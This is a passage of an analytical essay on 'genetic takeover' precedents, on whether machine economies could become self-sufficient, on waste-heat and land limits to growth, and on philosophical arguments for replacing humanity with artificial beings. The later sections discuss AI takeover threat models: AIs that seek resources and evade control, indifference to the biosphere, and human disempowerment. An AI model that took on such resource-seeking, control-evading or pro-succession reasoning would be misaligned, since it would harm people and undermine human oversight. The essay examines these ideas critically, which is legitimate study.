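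In *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis* (2007), Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues looked for inheritance in crystals of potassium hydrogen phthalate rather than clay, because this salt suited a well-defined test. They split "mother" crystals, let the pieces keep growing in a fluorescent solution and compared the glowing patterns. They concluded that researchers need to work out how flaws in the crystals form. Even perfect inheritance in this salt would not show that clay can do the same. In *How crystals that sense and respond to their environments could evolve*, Schulman and Winfree studied how crystal genomes might give rise to complex forms, but they used a general model of crystal growth.

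Leslie Mullen's *Life's Crystal Code* reports that some scientists discount the theory because life today shows no sign of a mineral origin. Cairns-Smith could reply that the minerals would have left no trace. But then living cells can't provide evidence for his theory, so the evidence has to come from the laboratory.

The physicist Paul Davies, whom Tyler also quotes, agreed that there was very little experimental evidence but thought "the basic principle of genetic takeover is sound". *Genetic Takeover* describes this principle generally. An organism makes a second substance for some other purpose, and that substance comes to carry inherited information and gradually replaces the original genetic material. This could happen even if it never happened with clay.

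### Culture as the next replicator

Dawkins had suggested in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that a new takeover might be starting. Genes built brains, and brains let tunes, ideas and techniques spread from person to person. He called these units of culture memes and treated them as replicators, because people copy them, they change, and some spread better than others. In *The Blind Watchmaker* he added that if memes ever left DNA behind, computers would lead the way. In what he called science fiction, he imagined a robot scholar in the distant future who writes a book called *Electronic Takeover* and realises that DNA was an early replicator that computers displaced.

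The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to take over from DNA. He gave a talk on the subject in 1987 and published it in 1989 as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*. *Mind Children* (1988), which also describes how a human mind might move into a machine bit by bit, starts from Cairns-Smith's theory. Moravec compared genes to the clay in that theory and culture to the RNA. Humans once inherited almost everything through genes, but they now also depend on a growing body of information in brains, libraries and computers. Moravec acknowledged that culture still needed living people. He wrote that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" when the takeover is complete, which would happen once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.

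Biologists disagree about whether culture can escape genetic control. According to Nautilus, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that culture has already overtaken genes as the main force in human evolution because it spreads faster. Others think genes keep culture "on a leash", as Charles Lumsden and Edward Wilson put it in 1981. According to a passage quoted in On Memetics, if people picked up habits that left them with fewer surviving children, natural selection would favour people who were choosier about what they learned, so culture could never become fully independent of genes.

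That argument works only while culture has to pass through human brains. Natural selection can make people choosier over many generations, but it can't change how a computer learns. If machines could keep a culture going by themselves, genes would have no way to constrain it. The argument gives some reason to doubt that human culture has escaped from genes, but little reason to think that machine culture never could.

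### Are AIs descendants?

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that future AIs would literally be humanity's descendants. He treats descent as a technical term in a general theory of Darwinian selection, in which DNA is only one case. He defines a thing's descendants as the similar future things that it causes to exist, if they tend to do the same in turn. A novel that inspires similar novels has descendants in this sense. A kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles the same way also has descendants, but that lineage soon ends, and the pebbles have little in common with the person who kicked the first one.

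Hanson thinks the descendants most worth favouring inherit many of one's features, most need one's support, do the least harm to one's other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to meet these criteria well, since AIs already absorb as much of human culture as they can. He also thinks evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He therefore thinks people are wrong to see future AIs as rivals rather than descendants.

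Readers objected that biologists use the word for biological offspring, and that broadening its meaning gives nobody a reason to care. The first objection is mostly about vocabulary. Hanson states his definition and applies it consistently, and it resembles the usual definition of a replicator.

The second objection is stronger. Even pebbles can have descendants, so being a descendant can't be enough to make something valuable, and Hanson relies on further conditions to pick out the descendants that matter. One of those conditions counts against a violent takeover, because machines that killed humanity would do the greatest possible harm to people's other descendants, including all their children. Descendants can also be rivals of their living ancestors, as when a king's son threatens his father's throne, and future AIs would live alongside people.

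Hanson's claim that evolved creatures indulge their descendants also describes how those creatures behave. It doesn't show that people ought to treat AIs that way, and the readers who objected clearly don't feel indulgent toward AIs.

### Counting bits

Gillings and colleagues compare digital information with the information in DNA. They place digital code after RNA, DNA and human culture in a sequence, and argue that a comparable evolutionary transition is already under way.

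They estimate that people stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes of digital information in 2014. All the cells on Earth contained about 5.3 × 10³⁷ pairs of DNA letters. One byte can represent four pairs, so the DNA amounted to 1.325 × 10³⁷ bytes. If digital storage S grows at a yearly rate g and the amount of DNA D stays the same, the two become equal after

t = ln(D/S) / ln(1 + g)

years. D/S is about 2.65 × 10¹⁵. Gillings and colleagues give a growth rate of 30 to 38 per cent a year and also say that storage has doubled about every 2.5 years, which is about 32 per cent.

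| Yearly growth | Years from 2014 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 135 | about 2149 |
| 32% | 128 | about 2142 |
| 38% | 110 | about 2124 |

Gillings and colleagues estimate that digital information will overtake the information in the biosphere's DNA in about 110 years, which requires the fastest growth rate in the table. Elsewhere they write that this will happen within a century, which would require growth of about 43 per cent a year. Their abstract also describes the two amounts as already of "a similar magnitude", but by their own figures DNA held about 2.65 million billion times as much information.

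Growth could easily stop before then. A 20-terabyte hard drive weighs about 0.7 kilograms, so enough of these drives to match the capacity of the biosphere's DNA would weigh more than six times as much as the Moon. Storage would have to become vastly more compact for the trend to last.

The result also depends on whether one counts each person's genome once or counts the copy in every cell. By the first method, digital storage in 2014 was already about 500 times larger than the total for humanity. For the second, *Our Cyborg Future* quotes an estimate by Hilbert and Priscila López that all the world's devices stored 2.4 × 10²¹ bits in 2007, while the DNA in one adult holds about 10²³, or about forty times as much. But a single human genome would fit into about 1.5 gigabytes, and the rest of the adult's total comes from trillions of nearly identical copies.

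*Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) instead measures how fast information moves. According to Big Think, it estimates that the biosphere transmits 10²⁴ bits per second. At that rate, living things transmit about 25 times as much information every second as all the world's digital storage could hold in 2014.

Even a correct count would not show that a replicator had taken over, because a takeover depends on what the information does. The DNA in a bacterium specifies the machinery that copies it, whereas a video on a server does nothing to build servers, however many copies people make. Only a small part of all stored data, such as chip designs and factory software, helps to make new computers, and people still have to use it. Digital storage could therefore exceed all the DNA on Earth while humans remained in control. Machines could also take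 over with far less data than a forest contains, if they had the factories and data needed to make more machines.

Gillings and colleagues reply to part of this. They accept that digital systems can't reproduce without energy and instructions, but they say the same is true of a starving animal or one with a damaged reproductive programme. But a healthy animal finds its own food, while even a perfectly working data centre needs people to supply its electricity and replace its parts.

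### How far the precedent goes

Moravec's condition for a complete takeover has not been met, because people still build and repair the hardware that copies digital information. In Cairns-Smith's terms, that information is like the RNA that coated the clay before RNA could copy itself.

Even if machines became independent, the best-supported precedent does not suggest that organisms would disappear. DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information, but RNA still does much of the cell's work. Krupovic and Koonin report that making proteins, which depends on RNA throughout, uses at least half the energy of a fast-growing bacterium, and they describe the later evolution of cells as a takeover by the ribosome. If machines took over in a similar way, living things would continue to work inside the new system. Gillings and colleagues consider a similar outcome, a fusion in which organisms and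 digital systems divide tasks between them, although they also think the two might compete.

A takeover that removed every organism would look more like the clay story, in which the old replicators became useless and disappeared. This precedent has the least evidence behind it. It also offers less continuity between old and new replicators, because Dawkins's account does not require the patterns in the crystals to pass into RNA. Machines that carried on human culture but not genes would similarly not inherit the information in DNA.

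They could avoid part of that break by storing and using genomes in digital form. Gillings and colleagues point out that scientists have already re-created a bacterium from a stored sequence and that digital copying is almost free of errors. But genes in an archive would lack the living cells that surrounded genes throughout the change from RNA to DNA.

If RNA stored genes before DNA did, a line of descent can survive a change in its genetic material. The loss of DNA would therefore not by itself prove that everything life started had ended. This counts against the view that a successor must have DNA by definition.

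We can learn much less from these earlier replacements about whether replacing life with machines would be good. Any organisms with RNA genomes almost certainly felt nothing, like the microbes that the Great Oxidation killed, and clay crystals had nothing to lose. Today, organisms with DNA include people and many other animals that can suffer. Anyone who welcomes machine successors needs to show that what the machines would bring is worth the loss of these lives, and the replacement of one genetic material by another can't show that.

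Hindsight also makes the earlier replacements look better than they might otherwise, because everyone who can judge them descends from the side that won. Dawkins suggests that his robot scholar might see a kind of justice in life's return to silicon, which is also found in clay minerals, but humans who might disagree may no longer exist by then.

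## A machine civilisation that destroys the biosphere as a by-product

A machine economy could destroy most life on Earth without anyone intending it. Cyanobacteria harmed other microbes by releasing oxygen as they grew, and factories that kept growing without human control could do comparable damage by giving off heat and covering land. Unlike grey goo, the factories wouldn't need to feed on organisms. But such an economy would first have to run without people, and no existing machines can do that.

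### What machines would need to run without people

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who forecasts AI development at the evaluation organisation METR, defines an AI population as self-sufficient if the AI systems and the machinery they control could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power stations and the buildings that house their chips. To expand, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. In time they would also have to replace materials that ran short and cope with heat and pollution from their own industry.

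Copying software is only a small part of how a self-sufficient AI population would reproduce. A computer can copy a program quickly, but the copy needs a chip and electricity to run. Cotra expects that AIs could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient. Those gains would eventually run out, and further growth would take more hardware. In von Neumann's terms, a program that copies itself onto a working computer has nearly all its parts already made, but a self-sufficient AI population would have to make its parts from ore.

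Cotra thinks today's AI systems clearly lack the necessary abilities. In a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep them running. Capable robots are also scarce. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, put the number of humanoid robots in 2025 at about 10,000, all made by an industry that people organise.

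Cotra thinks machines are more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that control software limits robots more than their bodies do. Lee replies that robot hands are far less sensitive than human ones and that robots break down too often. He expects machines to do 99 per cent of many jobs and still need a person for the rest, in mines, forests and crawl spaces all over the world. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have good financial reasons to train AI on that knowledge, and that capable systems could work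 out the rest by trial and error.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a reason to worry less about robots' dexterity. Amputees farm and weld using hooks with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and factories could replace tools designed for human hands. This is a good reply on dexterity, but it doesn't address repairs or unwritten knowledge, where Lee's case is stronger.

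Robots that could do every job would also have to replace themselves faster than they wore out. Zaccone and colleagues express this with a number P:

P = (r/δ) × exp(Ka)

Here a is the number of robots in billions, and r is the rate at which each robot contributes to new ones while robots are still few. δ is the rate at which robots wear out, and K describes how each robot's productivity changes as their number grows. The robots can sustain their own growth only if P is greater than 1. If they last five years on average and K is zero, each must contribute more than a fifth of a new robot per year. If K is positive, there may be a critical number below which the robots dwindle and above which their growth accelerates. Nobody can estimate r or K yet, because robots don't run their own production.

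### How fast a machine economy could grow

Binder asks how fast an economy could grow once AI could do all human cognitive work and operate robots. He takes 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and applies another idea of von Neumann's, a method for finding the fastest an economy can grow by feeding its output back into production. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have no workers.

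The start would be slower. Binder acknowledges that the factories and machines for such an economy do not exist, and he expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also forecasts a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, perhaps under AI management. For comparison, *The Industrial Explosion* reports that the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

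Binder calculated what production methods allow, assuming AI that nobody has built. The result still matters for the biosphere, because even much slower growth reaches a physical limit if it continues on one planet.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) examines how long energy use can grow before this heat makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable.

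Humanity uses about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year, an average power of about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, some 6,000 times as much. If energy use grows at a yearly rate g, waste heat reaches a fraction f of absorbed sunlight after

t = ln(6,000 f) / ln(1 + g)

years. With growth of 1 per cent a year, it reaches 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight in about 410 years.

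Balbi and Lingam then use an energy-balance model, in which the planet warms until it radiates away as much heat as it receives from sunlight and industry together. They calculate when the warming would pass 6, 12 and 42 °C, thresholds that range from harm to the biosphere to the eventual loss of liquid water. In the simplest balance of this kind, the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its surface temperature T in kelvins, so that

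f = (T/288)⁴ − 1

where 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, is roughly today's average. This formula gives the following times from now:

| Eventual warming | Waste heat as share of absorbed sunlight | Growth of 1% a year | Tenfold growth per century | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 1% | 410 years | 180 years | 6 years |
| 6 °C | 9% | 630 years | 270 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | 18% | 700 years | 300 years | 10 years |
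| 42 °C | 72% | 840 years | 360 years | 12 years |
| 85 °C (boiling point) | 181% | 930 years | 400 years | 13 years |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet whose energy use grows by about 1 per cent a year would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth. On Earth that growth began around 1800, so about 800 years remain. In work described by UC San Diego, the physicist Murphy assumed tenfold growth each century and found that the Earth's surface would reach boiling point in just over 400 years, which agrees with the table.

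The simple formula probably overestimates how long the biosphere would last, because it leaves out the extra water vapour that a warmer atmosphere would hold. In the climate models of the brightening Sun, a runaway greenhouse begins when sunlight is 10 to 22 per cent stronger than today. If waste heat had the same effect as extra sunlight and grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach that level in 640 to 720 years.

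All these dates assume that growth continues for centuries. A rate of 1 per cent is not high by past standards. Naudé (2026) notes in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that world energy use has doubled about every 35 years, or close to 2 per cent a year. But human demand might level off. The United Nations projection that Zaccone and colleagues use has the human population peaking and then declining, and more efficient technology can reduce the energy each person needs. Falling birth rates would not slow a machine economy that could manufacture its own workers.

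Naudé places the thermodynamic limit to growth less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after somebody invents an artificial superintelligence. By the table's arithmetic, energy use that doubled every two years would reach the level that causes 42 °C of warming in 24 years. Binder's yearly doubling would shorten that to 12 years, if energy use rose in step with output.

In such a fast expansion, temperatures would lag far behind the heat output. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the last row of the table before it had released enough heat to warm the whole ocean by 2 °C. The land would warm sooner, but most of the damage would still be to come. In Gazeau's model, delayed waste, such as heat stored slowly in an ocean, lets activity overshoot the hard threshold. Slower growth would give machines more time to react, and they would have a selfish reason to do so,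 since chips and power stations also work badly in the heat.

### Escaping the heat limit

Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in their speculative essay *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that solar and wind power are safe for computing because they only redirect energy that the Sun has already delivered. This is nearly right for wind, but Balbi and Lingam also count heating by solar panels, which are dark and absorb light that paler ground would have reflected. This heating has a limit. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it, and even if panels absorbed all of that reflected light, the simple energy balance gives 27 °C of warming. Heating from nuclear power, or from sunlight that machines collected in space and beamed down, would have no such limit.

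Balbi and Lingam discuss ending growth, building sunshades and moving industry into space as ways to keep waste heat from overheating the planet. To hold the average temperature steady, a sunshade would have to block as much heat as industry added. If waste heat equalled half of today's absorbed sunlight, the shade would have to block half the sunlight, leaving plants with the other half. It would therefore do more to keep machines at their operating temperature than to preserve photosynthesis.

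Moving industry into space would keep its waste heat off the Earth. Zhu and Zhu warn that cooling is difficult there because machines in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiation. They estimate that gigawatts of computing would need radiators several square kilometres in area. Rocket launches also heat the Earth, so a data centre in orbit would have to run long enough to make up for the heating caused by its launch. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out that machines, unlike human settlers, don't need Earth-like conditions. But it also predicts that off-world industry will depend on the Earth's economy while it is being built up.

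The possibility of moving into space therefore weakens any claim that a growing machine civilisation *must* overheat the Earth, but the machines might not leave in time. If they did not value the biosphere, they would move only when building in space took fewer resources than building on a hot planet, and by then many organisms might be dead.

### Land, light and air

Machines could displace land life before their heat became dangerous. Suppose they ran on solar panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, on ground that received an average of 200 watts per square metre. Supplying today's energy use would take about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. An economy 300 times as large would cover all the land on Earth. Growth of 1 per cent a year would produce an economy of that size in about 570 years, and doubling every year would do so in a little over eight.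 Its waste heat would still be too low to cause 6 °C of warming. Nuclear power stations would take up much less land, so an economy that used them would reach the heat limit before it ran out of land.

Panels that covered the land would shade out forests and grasslands but leave most of the ocean's food web in place. If machines covered the sea as well, the algae at its surface would die, followed by the animals that depend on them. Microbes that live on chemical energy from rock would be largely unaffected.

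Machines might also work better in air without oxygen or moisture, which corrode metal, and an economy with no animals to keep alive would have no use for either. Removing the oxygen would kill nearly all animals, but it would let anaerobic microbes return to the surface habitats they lost in the Great Oxidation.

Removing oxygen from the atmosphere is the least convincing of the three routes because there is so much of it. The air holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and using it up by rusting steel would take more than a million years of production at today's rate. Chip factories already control the air inside their buildings, which is far easier than changing the air outside. An economy large enough to change the chemistry of the whole atmosphere would probably have caused serious overheating already.

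### Would machines stop for the sake of life?

Whatever controlled a machine economy might limit its growth if it cared about living things. One argument against expecting such restraint is that an AI with an ambitious goal can usually achieve more with more energy and material. If its goals give no weight to living things, it would treat a forest only as land and sunlight to use. For the same reason, Bostrom's calculating device kills the person who asked for the answer, without any hostility.

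Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept a conditional version of this argument. Extra resources could help a system achieve some other goal, but whether it would seek them depends on the system and its constraints. They stress that not every capable AI must seek power. One with a modest task, for example, might not need a second power station.

Another reply is that an AI would need to care only a little about life to spare it. The Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could build throughout the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this reply in a 2024 essay, arguing that an indifferent agent has no reason to give up even that little. He is right about a completely indifferent agent, but developers train AI systems on human writing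 and preferences, and complete indifference is a stronger assumption than imperfect values. However, the loss would be small only for a civilisation that had already spread into space. An economy still confined to the Earth would have nearly all its resources in the planet's land and sunlight.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet the conditions for natural selection, because systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies and armies keep those that give them an advantage. He thinks this will make systems that gather resources and evade control more common, even if most developers would prefer otherwise. Applied to the biosphere, the argument suggests that an economy that left half its land wild would lose ground to a rival that used all of it. Binder describes similar pressure between governments. If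 one state bans the robots, he expects the industry to move to a neighbouring one.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The selfish machine?* (2024), compare AI development to domestication instead. Dog breeders have often selected for docility, and people could select for obedience when they choose which AI systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes. Machines in an independent economy would reproduce this way, so the reply applies mainly to the period before machines become self-sufficient.

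Selection also requires competitors. A single coordinated system that checked every copy of itself for errors might not evolve, in which case Hendrycks's argument would give no reason to expect it to expand. The indifference argument would still apply. The two arguments don't establish that machines would destroy the biosphere, but together they show that nobody would have to choose that outcome for it to happen.

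### Four different endings

A machine takeover could stop at any of several points. One is what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic way of getting it back, although they may remain numerous and prosperous. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical route to this, in which robots become legal persons, then the main producers and consumers, and finally most of the electorate, while stock markets rise without people benefiting. The machines wouldn't have to be self-sufficient, because AI could control a world in which people still did much of the physical work, and no species would have to die out.

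Sienicki and Sienicki argue that severe disruption or even the collapse of civilisation would not be enough to show that humans would go extinct. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an argument for extinction has to explain why every group of survivors would die. Cotra adds that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed the last people, or they would not survive either.

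Most ways of killing humanity, such as a pandemic or a war that AI systems started, would spare most other organisms. Wiping out complex life would require something that affected Earth's whole surface, such as a shortage of light or sustained heat. At 42 °C of warming, the average surface temperature would be about 57 °C, between the lower and higher heat limits that researchers have proposed for land plants. Many microbes grow at higher temperatures.

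To sterilise the planet with heat, machines would have to keep the surface too hot for any organism for hundreds of thousands of years, the time warmth takes to reach the deepest microbes. A runaway greenhouse would make the surface that hot. An economy that stopped growing when its waste heat reached 22 per cent of absorbed sunlight would still need more than 4,000 years to supply the energy to vaporise the ocean, even if none of that heat escaped into space. If the machines broke down in the meantime, their waste heat would stop too. Sterilisation as a by-product therefore requires machines that keep working on a planet far too hot for today's chips, or that run the heat source from somewhere else.

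The claims that AI would end humanity and that it would end all life thus need separate arguments. Evidence that AI systems could escape human control supports the possibility of human disempowerment, and perhaps extinction, but has very little bearing on whether microbes in the rock would survive. The case for the end of complex life depends on how long machines would keep expanding on Earth and whether they would value anything living there.

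What would be lost also depends on the outcome. Disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition even if every forest survived. If machines replaced everything except microbes, an ecocentrist would count nearly everything as lost, while Greaves's verdict would depend largely on how well the machines, or any beings they created, could live.

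## The proposal to replace humanity with artificial beings

A machine economy could end humanity without anyone choosing that outcome, but some philosophers and technologists think people should choose it, or at least welcome it, if the machines would live better lives than humans do. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, sets out the argument step by step.

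He assumes that engineers will one day be able to build artificial minds that match human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices and frailties. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. When people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
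2. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans.
3. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that support humans would do more good if they supported artificial beings.
4. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
5. Once such beings are possible, humanity should therefore bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

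Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the one before. The final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether people have a duty to do this. It might only be the "good and decent thing" to do, and people might keep the right to have human children.

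### Does anyone owe the future a better world?

Shiller defends the first premise by analogy with climate policy. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich themselves by ruining the climate for later generations. But climate policy also affects who meets whom and which children are born, so the people in the ruined world would owe their existence to the bad policy, and it would have made none of them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, he sees no good reason to condemn that choice without also recommending that people choose the future with more well-being.

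He adds that most policies with long-term effects do some harm and some good. If only the harm counted, nearly every policy would be wrong.

This second point doesn't support as much as he needs it to, because benefits can make up for harms even if there is no duty to produce them. For example, a government planning a railway can weigh future accidents against future convenience without owing anyone a railway. The first point is harder to answer, but its conclusion is about how possible futures compare, and it doesn't settle how much people must give up for the better one.

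### Better lives and limited resources

Evolution shaped human bodies and minds for survival and reproduction, and Shiller thinks people are less happy as a result. They age, fall ill, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly, and a designer of artificial beings could leave all this out.

One objection is that hardship gives life some of its depth. Shiller agrees that it may, but replies that designers could include as much hardship as was good for the artificial beings, even gambling problems. Evolution is very unlikely to have given humans exactly the right amount.

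Shiller expects improving humans to be harder than creating artificial beings, because human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and land.

The third premise matters most on a crowded planet. Artificial beings that had spread through the solar system would need only a very small share of their resources to spare the biosphere and keep billions of people alive. Someone who wanted to maximize happiness could reply that those resources would support more happy machines. But Shiller himself suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. That leaves a dispute about how many humans there should be, and his argument no longer supports having none.

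He acknowledges that some readers will treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, but he still wants them to identify which one is false.

### What happens to other species

In a footnote, Shiller mentions a stronger thesis that he finds "about as plausible": people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial beings as well. Wild animals often live short and desperate lives, so he thinks it would be good to replace them with beings that flourish.

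In the main text, however, he accepts that something of value would be lost if artificial creatures took over the whole natural environment, and he suggests that they could live on part of the Earth's resources while the rest returned to nature. Which plan is better depends on how much wild nature matters compared with additional happy lives, and he doesn't settle that question.

If only well-being counts, the same reasoning applies to plants. A forest without animals contains no well-being, so its land and sunlight would do more good supporting artificial beings. This could leave only microbes on Earth, as an expanding machine economy could, but someone would have caused it deliberately and for moral reasons.

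The ban on force also does little to protect animals. Unlike people, they can't decide to stop breeding, so anyone who carried out the stronger thesis would have to sterilise or kill them.

In *After The Humans Are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about humans for almost the opposite reason. He wants humanity replaced partly because it is so destructive to other species. He cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species could be extinct within 100 years if humans keep damaging the biosphere at the present rate. His replacement, "Homo sapiens 2.0", would be a race of machines with humanity's art, science and better moral qualities, which would leave the rest of life in peace.

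Dietrich also argues that education can't cure the worst human behaviour because much of it, including rape and child abuse, has evolutionary origins. Those origins are contested, and even if he is right about them, it doesn't follow that education can't help. Murder rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the Middle Ages, far too quickly for genetic change to explain it. The environmental half of his case is better, but humans could address it by doing less damage. It also depends on the machines protecting the biosphere, and an independent machine economy could harm it more than people do.

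The chemist Michael Mautner, who thinks people have a duty to preserve and spread organic life, opposes replacement altogether.

### Offspring and insurance

People can also have reasons to create artificial successors without wanting humanity to end. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that doing so could give more meaning to the lives of people today. He starts from a thought experiment by Samuel Scheffler, in which you will live a normal lifespan but know that a disaster will kill everyone else 30 days after your death. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would take away much of the point of your life, even though you would not live to see the disaster. For example, there would be little reason to look for a cure for cancer if nobody would be left to use it.

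Scheffler concludes that the meaning of people's lives depends partly on others living after them, which he calls the collective afterlife. Danaher thinks these others needn't be human, though they would have to see the world and value things in broadly human ways. Artificial beings like this could be much less vulnerable to disease, so a future with them might be more secure than one that depended on biological children.

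This helps Shiller with his fourth premise. If the last humans knew that beings with similar concerns would carry on their work, dying out might be much less painful for them. But the argument from security supports having both kinds of offspring. Suppose humans have a 20 per cent chance of dying out over some period and artificial beings a 10 per cent chance. Replacing humans lowers the chance that nobody is left from 20 to 10 per cent, while keeping both lowers it to 2 per cent if the risks are independent. They might not be, since the artificial beings could endanger humans, but Danaher's beings are supposed to share human values.

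In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose building humanoid robots as successors if climate change or an incurable virus makes human extinction likely. They think extinction would be a great loss and would prefer to prevent it, but the robots would preserve as much of human life as possible. Each robot might study one person and learn that person's memories, voice, tastes and attachments. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot take the place of her dying daughter.

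Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that these robots would be conscious, but think they would preserve part of the value of the human world because they could behave morally towards one another and keep human culture going. The robots might also restart life from chemical ingredients and speed up its evolution until something like humans appeared. If a disaster had sterilised the Earth, this would bring back nucleic-acid life, but the new organisms would not be descended from those that had died.

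Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that the money and effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. Creating successors as insurance against extinction also seems to fail if a hostile AI causes the extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of artificial successors might defeat such an AI, but Erler points out that a network that powerful could presumably have saved humanity. He accepts that planning for the worst is sensible, since prevention might fail. He has greater doubts about what value the successors would have if none of them could experience anything.

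### A civilisation with nobody in it

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how a civilisation might lose consciousness while becoming more capable. The scenario begins with uploaded minds that compete for work. An upload might ask why it should know arithmetic when it can buy time on an arithmetic module. It then hires other modules to write and to make decisions. Uploads that hand over more of their thinking get more done, so they spread and displace those that keep thinking for themselves.

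In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Sotala describes the final stage as people handing all their thinking to programs that aren't conscious. The economy could still produce inventions and even new scientific theories, but nobody would enjoy or understand them. No single step has to look like a disaster, because each purchase makes the buyer more successful and hardly changes their outward behaviour.

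It is uncertain whether this could happen. If consciousness comes with any sufficiently flexible intelligence, the modules would together form a conscious mind. If consciousness depends on a particular way of organising a brain, competition might well remove it. Bostrom thinks that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which forms of intelligent life succeed.

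An unconscious machine civilisation would be a catastrophe by the standards of many people who favour succession. Shiller wants better lives, which a system that feels nothing could not have, although some philosophers think achievement or knowledge could still be good for it. Dietrich expects his machines to be conscious and to wonder at the universe. Greaves would count the end of sentient life as the loss, however clever its replacement was. The unconscious civilisation would also have used up the resources meant to support the happy artificial beings.

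Erler tests the view that Bostrom's civilisation without consciousness could still have value by asking whether people would accept extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking. They might write a novel or become superb pianists, but neither they nor anyone else would ever be aware of it. He thinks few would want those years. The example is persuasive about the importance of experience, but it may exaggerate slightly, because someone who cares about finishing a novel might accept the extra years if other people could read it. Bostrom's civilisation would have no conscious readers.

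The danger is greater because nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test in which examiners ask a machine whether it thinks of itself as separate from its body and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation. They expect advanced language models to pass easily unless their training prevents it. These models learn from human writing about minds and bodies, so their answers may reflect only what people have written.

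A simple calculation shows how this uncertainty affects Shiller's case. Let h be the value of a future with humans, m the value of a future with conscious machines that live well, and p the probability that the machines really are conscious. If unconscious machines have no value, replacement has the higher expected value when

p × m > h

With p at 10 per cent, the machine future would have to be more than ten times as good as the human one. Shiller could answer that it might be a thousand times as good. But the formula compares only immediate replacement with no replacement. People could keep humanity going while they studied the question, and a delay of a few centuries would lose only a small part of a very long future, while replacing humanity by mistake could lose all of it.

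### Can new lives make up for lost ones?

Compensation normally goes to whoever suffered the loss. If machines killed everyone and then lived happily, their happiness wouldn't compensate the dead and could only increase total happiness. How humanity would end therefore matters a great deal, and Shiller's plan avoids killing.

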